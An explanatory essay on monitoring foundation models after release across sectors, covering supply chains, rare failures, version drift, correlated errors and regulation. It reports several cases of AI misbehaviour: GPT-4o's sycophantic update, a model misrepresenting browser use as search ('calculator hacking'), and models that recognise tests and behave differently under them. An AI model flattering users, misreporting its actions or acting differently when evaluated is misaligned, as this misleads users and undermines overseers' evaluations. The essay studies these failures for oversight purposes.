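# Monitoring and evaluating foundation models after release, across all the sectors that use them

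## How one model comes to be used in many sectors

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data that other organisations can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. The same model can write up medical consultations and sort a bank's complaints, and its developer may know little about either task. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a model, its use or its effects after release. This is difficult for foundation models because they are used in so many fields, each with its own practices and often its own regulator.

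### What makes it different from ordinary software

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the common base for many task-specific models. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey this incompleteness. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that firms can build into a variety of other systems. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

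Twenty years ago, a bank that wanted to sort complaints automatically would have had a programmer write rules or train a small statistical model on old complaints labeled with the correct category. Either system did nothing but sort complaints, so a tester knew what to test.

A foundation model is trained on a much less specific task. In the self-supervised training that Bommasani and colleagues describe, the training program hides a word in a sentence and has the model predict it. Nobody has to label the text, so the developer can use enormous quantities of it. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) describes two ways to adapt the finished model to a job. Prompting, which costs less, means giving the model a written description of the task, perhaps with a few examples. Fine-tuning alters the model itself through a further round of training on a small set of labelled examples. According to Bommasani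 and colleagues, nobody had specifically trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to take on new tasks from a description, or anticipated that it would.

Cost also leads developers to offer one model to many sectors. Training is so expensive that they have to spread the cost over many uses, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out.

Foundation models are now very widely used. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, which is a looser measure. These figures count people who open a chatbot. Other firms mostly reach a model through an API, a connection over which their software sends text to the model and gets an answer back. Google's API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026 (a token is a word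 or a piece of one), up 40% in three months. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that about 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* names customers that include a bank (Goldman Sachs), an insurer (State Farm) and a laboratory supplier (Thermo Fisher).

These counts still leave out many of the people a model affects. The first million business customers that OpenAI announced in *1 million businesses putting AI to work* are organisations that pay it directly, so the number excludes a patient whose doctor uses a note-taking program built on its models. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Tanjaya and Pratt say that billions of people use products that contain a foundation model, such as Google Search and Meta's apps.

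### One model, three products

A developer might, for example, train one language model and sell access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a note-taker for hospitals, which transcribes a doctor's conversation with a patient and has the model turn the transcript into a draft for the medical record. Another firm uses it to build a CV screener that scores job applications for employers. A bank builds a complaints system in which the model reads incoming letters, ranks them by urgency and drafts replies. The note-taker and the complaints system run on a cloud company's servers, while the CV screener runs on the model developer's servers.

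The example is invented, but it is close to those in *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), which also uses a medical note-taker and a hiring tool. In the paper's medical case, one organisation trains the model, a second fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the fine-tuning data, so at least four organisations have contributed to the product before it is used with a patient.

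| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Its training data and test results; live use only where it is also the host | The model, for every product at once |
| Host | The cloud company; for the CV screener, the developer | Text going in and out, as far as contracts allow | Which versions of the model it offers, and filters on the traffic |
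| Application developer | The two software firms; the bank | Its own prompts and its users' activity | Prompts, fine-tuning, added documents, the choice of model |
| Deployer | The hospital, the employers, the bank | The real case, and often how it turned out | Who uses the product, for what, and who checks the output |
| Affected person | The patient, the applicant, the customer | The outcome, perhaps without knowing that AI played a part | Very little, beyond complaining |

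One organisation can hold several of these roles. The bank is both application developer and deployer. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give real examples. OpenAI is developer, host and application developer for ChatGPT, while Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model developed by the French company Mistral. The affected person may not be a user, just as a job applicant does not use the CV screener.

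No party in the table sees the whole chain. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, treat this as normal, with each party generally seeing and controlling only the components it manages. The people who use a product understand best what they use it for, and so what could go wrong, but they may not know about limitations that someone further up the chain has already found. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes this point to argue against placing the whole legal burden on any one party.

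All the text passes through the host's servers, but two things limit the host's ability to monitor how the model is used. Users and application developers often expect the host to leave their data alone, as Stein and colleagues note, although hosts may still process it in anonymous form for safety and business reasons. The host also lacks information about what happens after the model produces the text. The cloud company may hold a copy of the draft medical note, but it does not know whether the doctor corrected the draft or what happened to the patient.

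Under EU law, model developers must give application developers documentation on the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the origin of its training data, according to the European Commission. But what the hospital learns about bad notes has to travel back up the chain, through a software firm and a cloud company, before it reaches anyone who can change the model.

A developer's update to its model can also break products built on it or make them behave in unexpected ways. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the downstream firm may be unable to undo the effect by any change of its own. It may have to find another supplier. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) explains that firms tend to stay with their current supplier because switching is expensive when a product depends on one model's quirks.

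Suppose an update makes a foundation model tend to miss the word "not" in long documents. A hospital finds a note that records an allergy the patient does not have. An employer turns down an applicant who had written that she did not need a visa. A bank tells a customer that he approved a payment, when his letter said he had not. This is a shared defect, a flaw in the model that appears in every product built on it, but each organisation sees only its own error, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

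A product's other parts can hide a shared defect or make it worse. The bank, for example, might check each draft against the payment record and never send out the error. Faults can also arise when the model itself has no defect. Neumann and Singh describe an employee who tells his company's support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and the language model writes a reply to match. His moment of stress results in a formal report. The language model followed the instructions it received from the rest of the system, and a test of that model alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

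Fine-tuning makes it harder still to separate the developer's work from the downstream firm's. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer supplies the base model and the computing power, while the downstream firm brings its own data and expertise. If the CV firm fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions and the screener then favours men, the fault could lie in the original model, the hiring data or the combination of the two. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup, whose ingredients can't be separated again. Under EU law the CV firm is responsible for its product, but it takes on a model developer's duties only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. The Commission set that threshold in non-binding guidelines and expects most firms to stay below it.

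### When anyone can download the model

Some developers sell access to a model without releasing it. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run such an open-weight model.

Suppose the developer in the example does this, and the bank moves its complaints desk to a machine in its own basement. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes this set-up, in which the user of the infrastructure is also its host. The bank gains control, because its copy changes only when the bank changes it. But no outside company sees the traffic, and if the developer repairs the missing "not", it cannot recall the old copy, so the bank gets the repair only if somebody there installs it.

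How much this limits monitoring depends on where people run their copies of the model. Stein and colleagues observe that a cloud company hosting an open-weight model still receives and processes the usage data. When people use private hardware, the hosts are many and small, so collecting data from them at scale would be difficult. Tanjaya and Pratt list this scattering of hosts as one of the five main obstacles to learning what foundation models do after release.

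Open weights also let outside researchers examine the model directly. But Neumann and Singh warn that the prompts, filters and databases a firm has put around the model can stay as opaque as before. Open models may also come with less documentation. The EU exempts developers of free and open-source models from the duty to document them for application developers, unless the model carries "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations.

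### Words for checking

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing before release. For example, the developer might ask the model several thousand medical questions and count the wrong answers. It can also include trials with real patients. EU law has a category of "testing in real-world conditions", which takes place outside the laboratory but before the product goes on the market.

Post-deployment monitoring covers anything measured after a model is deployed. Stein and colleagues include which industries build on the model, how people use the resulting products, and what harm or near-harm follows. For example, a hospital might count how often its doctors correct notes drafted by a model.

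Re-testing is the part of monitoring most like the original evaluation. It means running a set evaluation again on a model already in use, for instance asking the same medical questions after each update. Re-testing can show that the model has changed, but not that doctors have stopped reading its drafts.

An audit is an examination, before or after release, by people who did not build or run what they examine. They might check the model, a finished product, or whether the hospital keeps the count it says it keeps. Neumann and Singh criticize current audits for mostly treating either the model by itself or the finished product as a sealed box, and missing how the parts in between affect one another.

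### What a sector regulator normally does

A sector regulator is a public authority responsible for one field, such as medicines or finance. It usually begins checking a product by looking at its intended purpose. Before sale, the maker states that purpose and shows that the product meets the legal requirements. In the EU this step is called a conformity assessment. An independent body sometimes carries it out, and the maker declares the result with a CE mark. After sale, the maker monitors the product in use and corrects problems, while a public authority monitors the market. If a problem is serious, a withdrawal stops further supply and a recall takes back or disables products that customers already have. The US Food and Drug Administration works in a similar way with medicines. It tracks a drug's effects across the population and the observations of individual doctors, and it can require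 new warnings or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market.

The EU's AI Act applies this vocabulary to AI systems. It fits the hospital note-taker fairly well but the underlying model less well, because the model has no single purpose to check it against. The Act also treats an unplanned change that affects a product's compliance after sale as a "substantial modification", and a new version of the model could count as one even if the software firm changed nothing.

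In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the UK government proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because those uses vary so much. The paper contrasts a chatbot that summarises a long article with the same chatbot giving medical advice, and leaves existing regulators to handle the different risks because they know their own sectors. The government accepted that uses of AI can cut across these regulators' remits, and planned a central function to monitor risks across the economy without creating a new AI regulator to run it.

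## Why testing before release does not settle the matter

A model can pass its developer's tests before release and still cause trouble later. Its failures may be too rare to turn up in the tests, the developer may change the model, other firms may add things that make it more capable, or people may use it for something nobody thought to test. A regulator could tell developers to test more, which would cost far less than watching a model in every sector that uses it, but more testing would not rule out these problems.

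### Failures too rare to turn up

A model that passes all 10,000 of a developer's tests could still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

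If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would be low enough for many purposes if people used the model a few hundred times, but over a billion uses it would mean 300,000 failures. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't distinguish between these cases. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure, and someone would have to grade every answer.

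The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Even if they are, a model that serves many sectors may get few tests in some of them. If one use in a hundred is a medical note, 10,000 random tests will include about 100 medical notes. Passing all 100 shows only that the failure rate for notes is below 3%, which would not be enough to reassure a hospital.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give an example of this problem in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They tested whether fine-tuning a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on secure code made it less likely to write a particular security flaw. The model had to write a line of code that compares two secret tokens, and a careless version leaks information about the secret through the time it takes to run. In 2,000 runs, typically neither the original model nor the fine-tuned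 one wrote the careless version, so they could not tell whether fine-tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that it had.

They then developed a method that needs fewer graded runs. It exaggerates the difference between the two versions of the model until the failure becomes common, measures the failure rate there, and uses that to estimate the real rate. With about 1,000 graded runs, it can estimate rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. This is an advance, but the method requires the full output probabilities of both versions, which a hospital that buys an AI note-taker won't have. It also works only for a failure that somebody has already defined.

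Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test queries to forecast the risk of bad answers across a much larger set. Some queries are much more likely than others to draw out a bad answer, so they measure that probability for each test query, see how the highest probabilities grow as they add more queries, and extend the trend. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A developer could use this to decide whether a danger needs more work before release. However, the forecast relies on the ten riskiest test queries, so a different test set can give a different answer. It also assumes that people will send the released model the same mix of queries that the testers did.

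### A different model under the same name

Test results apply to the version that the developer tested, and other versions can behave differently. The best-known evidence, now dated, comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. One task was to say whether a number was prime, with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the level of chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told both models to think step by step. GPT-4 did this in March, when its answers averaged 638 characters. In June its answers averaged 4 characters, and it called nearly every number composite.

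Many readers of the study concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model can have an ability without showing it in response to a given prompt. A model gets its abilities from the long first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. They do repeat fine-tuning, which is cheap and changes how the model behaves. The objection addressed the study's first version, which tested only prime numbers, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and they argued that it had never been able to tell the two apart.

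The revised study includes composite numbers and still shows the fall. The critics probably got a different result because they left out every number with a factor below 30. Most randomly chosen composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and GPT-4 could identify those in March by working step by step. Even so, the critics are right that the study measured a change in behaviour and did not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

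The critics themselves say this is little help to a firm whose product has stopped working. In another of the tasks, the June version of GPT-4 put extra text around the code it wrote. Chen and colleagues counted this as a failure because the output would no longer run, while the critics saw it as an attempt to be more helpful. Under either interpretation, a product that passes the output straight to another program breaks. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a Columbia computer scientist who had built on GPT himself, described how a developer comes to trust a certain behaviour, which then changes without notice.

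In newer research from inside OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over four releases of the GPT-5 series. For the median kind, the rate varied more during the life of one release than between one release and the next. OpenAI edited the system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model before each conversation) during these periods, so it is hard to say how much of the variation came from those edits and how much from users. Whatever the cause, a bank that relies on results from release day may be relying on rates that have since changed. Re-testing would catch some of these changes.

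### What people add after release

A model can also become more capable without any change by its developer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the methods known at the time, including better prompts, fine-tuning, access to tools such as a web browser, and "scaffolding", which is software that splits a task into steps and passes information between them. To compare the methods, they estimated how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train.

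Most of the methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that the inventors of a method may have picked benchmarks that make it look good.

More recently, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this effect directly by running five models with three different scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, or 14 points higher when runs affected by a software fault are included. One of the scaffolds had a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that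 scaffold choice would matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in a software benchmark with a basic set-up and 62.2% with a better one.

People no longer need to be skilled engineers to add to a model. In *Self-Harness* (2026), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, a model improves its own scaffold while its weights stay the same. It looks for patterns in its failed attempts and proposes small changes to its instructions and tools, and the system keeps only the changes that pass another round of tests. Across three models and three benchmarks, performance improved in all nine cases, by as much as 40.6 percentage points. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini with an automatically built scaffold beat the larger GPT-5.4 without one on all four benchmarks.

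Sometimes spending more money on running a model is enough to improve its performance. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, raised the limit on tokens per task from 1 million to 10 million, models' performance on software engineering rose by about 25%.

Most additions are harmless, and firms make them to improve their products. They become a problem when a developer has released a model on the grounds that it is too weak to do something dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start somewhat below the dangerous level of capability. Some developers try to allow for additions in their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that tests its models with the tools and scaffolding currently available to attackers, and scores that developer 25% for its explanation of how it accounts for later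 improvements. Developers can't test with tools that don't exist yet, so they have to guess how large the buffer should be.

Starace, however, cites a study of six leading models, with almost 63,000 test runs, in which the scaffold had only a small effect on safety scores when the question format stayed the same. Additions after release may therefore change what a model can do much more than its tendency to cause harm. If so, a developer that tests for both has more reason to worry about its capability results going out of date than its safety results.

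### GPT-4o and the use nobody tested

Even if a model stays fixed and nothing is added to it, people can use it in new ways. Rao, Keller and colleagues note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that can't account for new uses. The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear.

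OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all under the same name. This update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal, a score used in training to make the model produce some answers more often than others, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

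Before release, OpenAI ran its usual checks:

- Its standard test sets, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- It gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, and they seemed to like it.
- Its safety tests looked mainly for harm by malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
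- Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly raised sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy. When good quantitative results conflicted with the vague unease of a few experts, OpenAI relied on the results, which it later called the wrong decision.

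The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to find the change fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The detection delay, the time between the start of the problem and its discovery by someone able to act on it, was about three days, and the full repair took about two more. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

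OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a priority. Flattery can do far more harm when someone is angry and about to leave their job than when they want help with a spreadsheet.

More testing of the same kind would not have helped, and a larger A/B test would probably have made the case for release look stronger. The A/B test involved real people in real conversations, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and people like sycophantic answers.

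Three days is also close to the best one can hope for. OpenAI developed the model, hosted it and ran the product, so it could see the problem and fix it without asking anyone. The flaw was common enough to show up in a weekend of ordinary conversations. Complaints from a hospital would have had to travel further up the supply chain to reach the developer.

### Whether better tests would be enough

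One could reply that this only shows the tests were poor. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, and it added such tests after the withdrawal. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. The method takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes details that identify the user, and deletes the old model's last answer. The unreleased model then writes a new answer in its place. Another model grades the new answers, and the share of bad ones is the forecast.

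Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations. For kinds of forbidden content that became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 when a new model came out, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The simulation also reduces another weakness of ordinary tests, which is that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

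The forecasts are not yet accurate enough to replace measurement after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering should reduce.

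Other limits will be harder to remove. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 failures. The sample also left out ChatGPT Enterprise and everything that other firms' software sends through the API, so it would include nothing from the note-taker, the CV screener or the bank's complaints system if they used an OpenAI model that way. Old conversations also can't include uses that people haven't taken up yet.

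A simulation might not have caught the sycophantic update. Conversations from early 2025 would have included requests for personal advice, and the new model would presumably have answered them with flattery, but a person or an automated search would still have had to flag the flattery as a problem. The automated search that Williams and colleagues used would have found calculator hacking before release. That is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

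The method also depends on monitoring, because it needs recent conversations from a model already in use, and only measuring again after release can show whether a forecast was right. Outsiders, who don't have the private conversations, make less accurate forecasts. Using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

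Tests before release remain the best protection against rare, severe dangers. If one conversation in ten million contains a request that succeeds in getting help with a poison gas, monitoring may find it only after the user has the answer. Testers don't have to wait for such a request, because they can generate their own. Jones and colleagues, for example, had a model write 100,000 requests designed to draw out dangerous instructions, such as how to make chlorine gas. OpenAI says that targeted tests are better than simulation for this kind of risk.

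Tests before release also find common failures with little effort. If a model fails one time in a hundred, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing the failure. Testers can choose questions with known answers, whereas a hospital may not learn for months that a note written by the model was wrong. The developer can also still withhold the model at this stage, and for an open-weight model this is the last chance to do so.

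## Whether checks by each sector's regulator are enough

Medicine, banking and employment already have regulators, and each of them could watch the AI products in its own field. If that were enough, nobody would need to set up anything new to monitor foundation models. The argument that it isn't enough goes like this:

1. One model serves many sectors.
2. Products built on that model share its defects.
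3. No sector regulator is responsible for the model, and none can easily get its developer to fix it.
4. So somebody has to look across sectors.

In *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Ezell and Loeb (2023) make this argument for the United States. They describe the harms of general-purpose language models as correlated across sectors and uses. In their view, the government needs to be able to monitor and investigate harms wherever they appear, and to hold developers responsible for harm that their decisions cause further down the supply chain. They think this may require a new federal agency working alongside the existing sector regulators.

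Hardly anyone disputes that one model serves many sectors. The rest of the argument is less secure.

### Shared defects

The missing "not" in the earlier example affected a hospital, an employer and a bank at once. In its 2023 white paper, the UK government concluded that any defect in a foundation model "could quickly affect all adapted products". "All" is probably too strong, because a firm that runs an old copy of the model won't get the fault, and a firm that checks every output may catch it.

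Measuring directly how far one defect spreads would require records from several sectors, which no party in the supply chain holds. Researchers have instead measured whether different AI models make the same mistakes. If unrelated models share mistakes, products built on the same model almost certainly do too.

The largest such study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

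Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. They acknowledge that this may be partly because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models tend to choose those. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so the exact figures may have changed.

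In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from Writer, another company, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in the first set, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. They may share a component that neither company has disclosed. If so, a hospital that bought one and a bank that bought the other would think they had independent suppliers, and so would their regulators.

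Shared errors also make it harder to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even different kinds of grader share errors, with ordinary language models repeating nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a "decision model". Agreement between two AI graders therefore gives a regulator less confirmation than it seems to.

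### People whom every system fails

Suppose three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly rejects two, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no job offers, but if they reject different people, everyone gets at least one. This example comes from Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, who use the term "systemic failure" for a case that every available system gets wrong. Testing one product at a time cannot reveal systemic failures.

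Researchers looked for systemic failures, where every service fails on the same input, in commercial AI services from 2020 to 2022. In one test, three services misrecognised 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings of spoken digits. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. The pattern held in all eleven datasets, which also covered text and images of faces.

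Improvements to the services mostly helped people who already had another service that worked, so each company could truthfully report progress even when people failed by all three services saw no benefit. When a service improved, about 27% of the errors it could have corrected were on cases that the other two also got wrong, but those cases made up only 10% of the corrections. Amazon's sentiment analysis service corrected 303 errors on one dataset in a year, none of them on cases that both of its competitors had got wrong.

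These services were built for single tasks, before most firms used foundation models. Kim and colleagues ran a similar analysis with 20 language models and real CVs and job descriptions. In their simulation, 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If the firms ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75^20, or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%, since every firm would interview the same people. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, so their rejections were not necessarily errors.

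*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses data on real applicants assessed by the models of one vendor, pymetrics, at many employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. An applicant would have to send 25 applications to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected from every position, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

It is less clear how much harm this does. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that once one firm has hired the candidate everybody ranks first, the next firm has to fill its vacancy from those who remain, so a shared model needn't leave more people unemployed. Kim and colleagues found some support for this view in a second simulation, in which 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants. When all the firms used one model, applicants who got jobs had employers they liked better, because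 people with offers had more to choose from. People with time to send many applications also had less of an advantage. Sending 30 instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when the firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when they ranked people at random.

A shared model changes who gets left out. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research from 2022 in which employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones. Discrimination varied greatly between employers, so an applicant who faced it from one employer might still get fair treatment from another. If all employers switched to models with the same bias, that chance would largely disappear.

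People also make the same mistakes as one another. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with dermatologists at diagnosing skin disease and found that the dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did. But the models' results overlapped more for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, while the dermatologists' results overlapped about equally across skin tones.

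The hiring research is therefore a good reason to compare employers with one another, but an employment regulator who could see many employers' decisions could do this without knowing anything about hospitals or banks. The case for looking across sectors depends more on the fact that the products run on the same model, and on Kim and colleagues' finding that even different models make mistakes in the same places.

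### Who can reach the developer

In its white paper, the UK government accepted much of the argument for cross-sector evaluation but rejected new rules for developers. It said that language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that risks which cross remits could go unaddressed without central monitoring. It planned a central function that would keep a register of AI risks, look for gaps between regulators, and help smaller regulators that lacked technical staff. The government also wanted this function to learn from industries that record failures and near misses.

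Businesses had asked for more coordination and complained that the patchwork of existing rules created uncertainty. Many of the more than 130 organisations and individuals who responded to an earlier policy paper wanted more central monitoring.

Yet the government called it "premature" to take specific regulatory action on foundation models. It worried that this would stifle innovation and discourage firms from adopting AI. It wanted a body to look across sectors but was not ready to give it power over developers.

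By February 2024, the UK government had partly changed its position. In its response to the consultation, it said that highly capable general-purpose systems posed particular challenges for a framework based on context. It had started to build the central function, with a team to assess risks across sectors. It also set out a case for binding requirements on the small number of organisations that develop the most capable systems, while sector regulators would continue to make rules for the use of AI. It still declined to legislate until it understood the risks better.

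Neither document shows that sector regulators have no power over developers. According to the white paper, some regulators might issue guidance or requirements for the developers of language models. A regulator that can't do this can still put pressure on a developer through the developer's customers.

In the example of the missing "not", a medical regulator could order the note-taker's maker to fix the fault or take the product off the market. The maker might add a check for negations, switch to another model, or ask the developer to repair the current one. Any of these would protect patients, but only repairing the model would also help the applicant and the bank customer. The developer may have little reason to hurry if hospitals bring in a small share of its revenue. Sector regulators lack an easy way to get the model repaired for everybody, and a reason to find out whether anybody else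 needs the repair.

### The case for regulating uses

Suppose a central evaluator finds that a model misses one negation in 500. Whether this is acceptable depends on what people do with the model. The error hardly matters in software that suggests films, but in a medical note it could be fatal, unless a pharmacist also checks each prescription against a separate list of allergies. The evaluator doesn't know whether the pharmacist does this, but the medical regulator can find out.

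A single standard for the model that was strict enough for allergy lists would hold back thousands of harmless products, such as those that handle film titles, while a looser one would endanger patients. The UK government proposed regulating uses for much the same reason.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing the context in which people use it. For example, an email asking staff to confirm their details by Friday might come from the personnel department or from a fraudster. The text can be identical, so the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Email providers can see the sender, the links and the number of recipients, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. On this view, a regulator who concentrates on the model is examining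 a part of the system that lacks the information needed to prevent harm.

The UK government warned that giving developers too much responsibility, merely because other firms could use their models in many ways, would hamper innovation. A developer held responsible for every possible use would probably forbid some useful ones. If the note-taker saves doctors an hour a day, delaying it also harms patients. These effects are hard to estimate, but a regulator that counts only the harms AI causes will tend to overlook them.

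I find these arguments convincing as reasons not to have a central body decide whether each product is safe.

These arguments are much weaker against counting incidents across sectors. A count imposes no standard on anyone, and it costs little if the sectors already collect reports. Narayanan and Kapoor's point still applies in one respect, because a rise in incidents may have nothing to do with the model. Somebody who knows the setting has to look into each case before anyone blames the developer.

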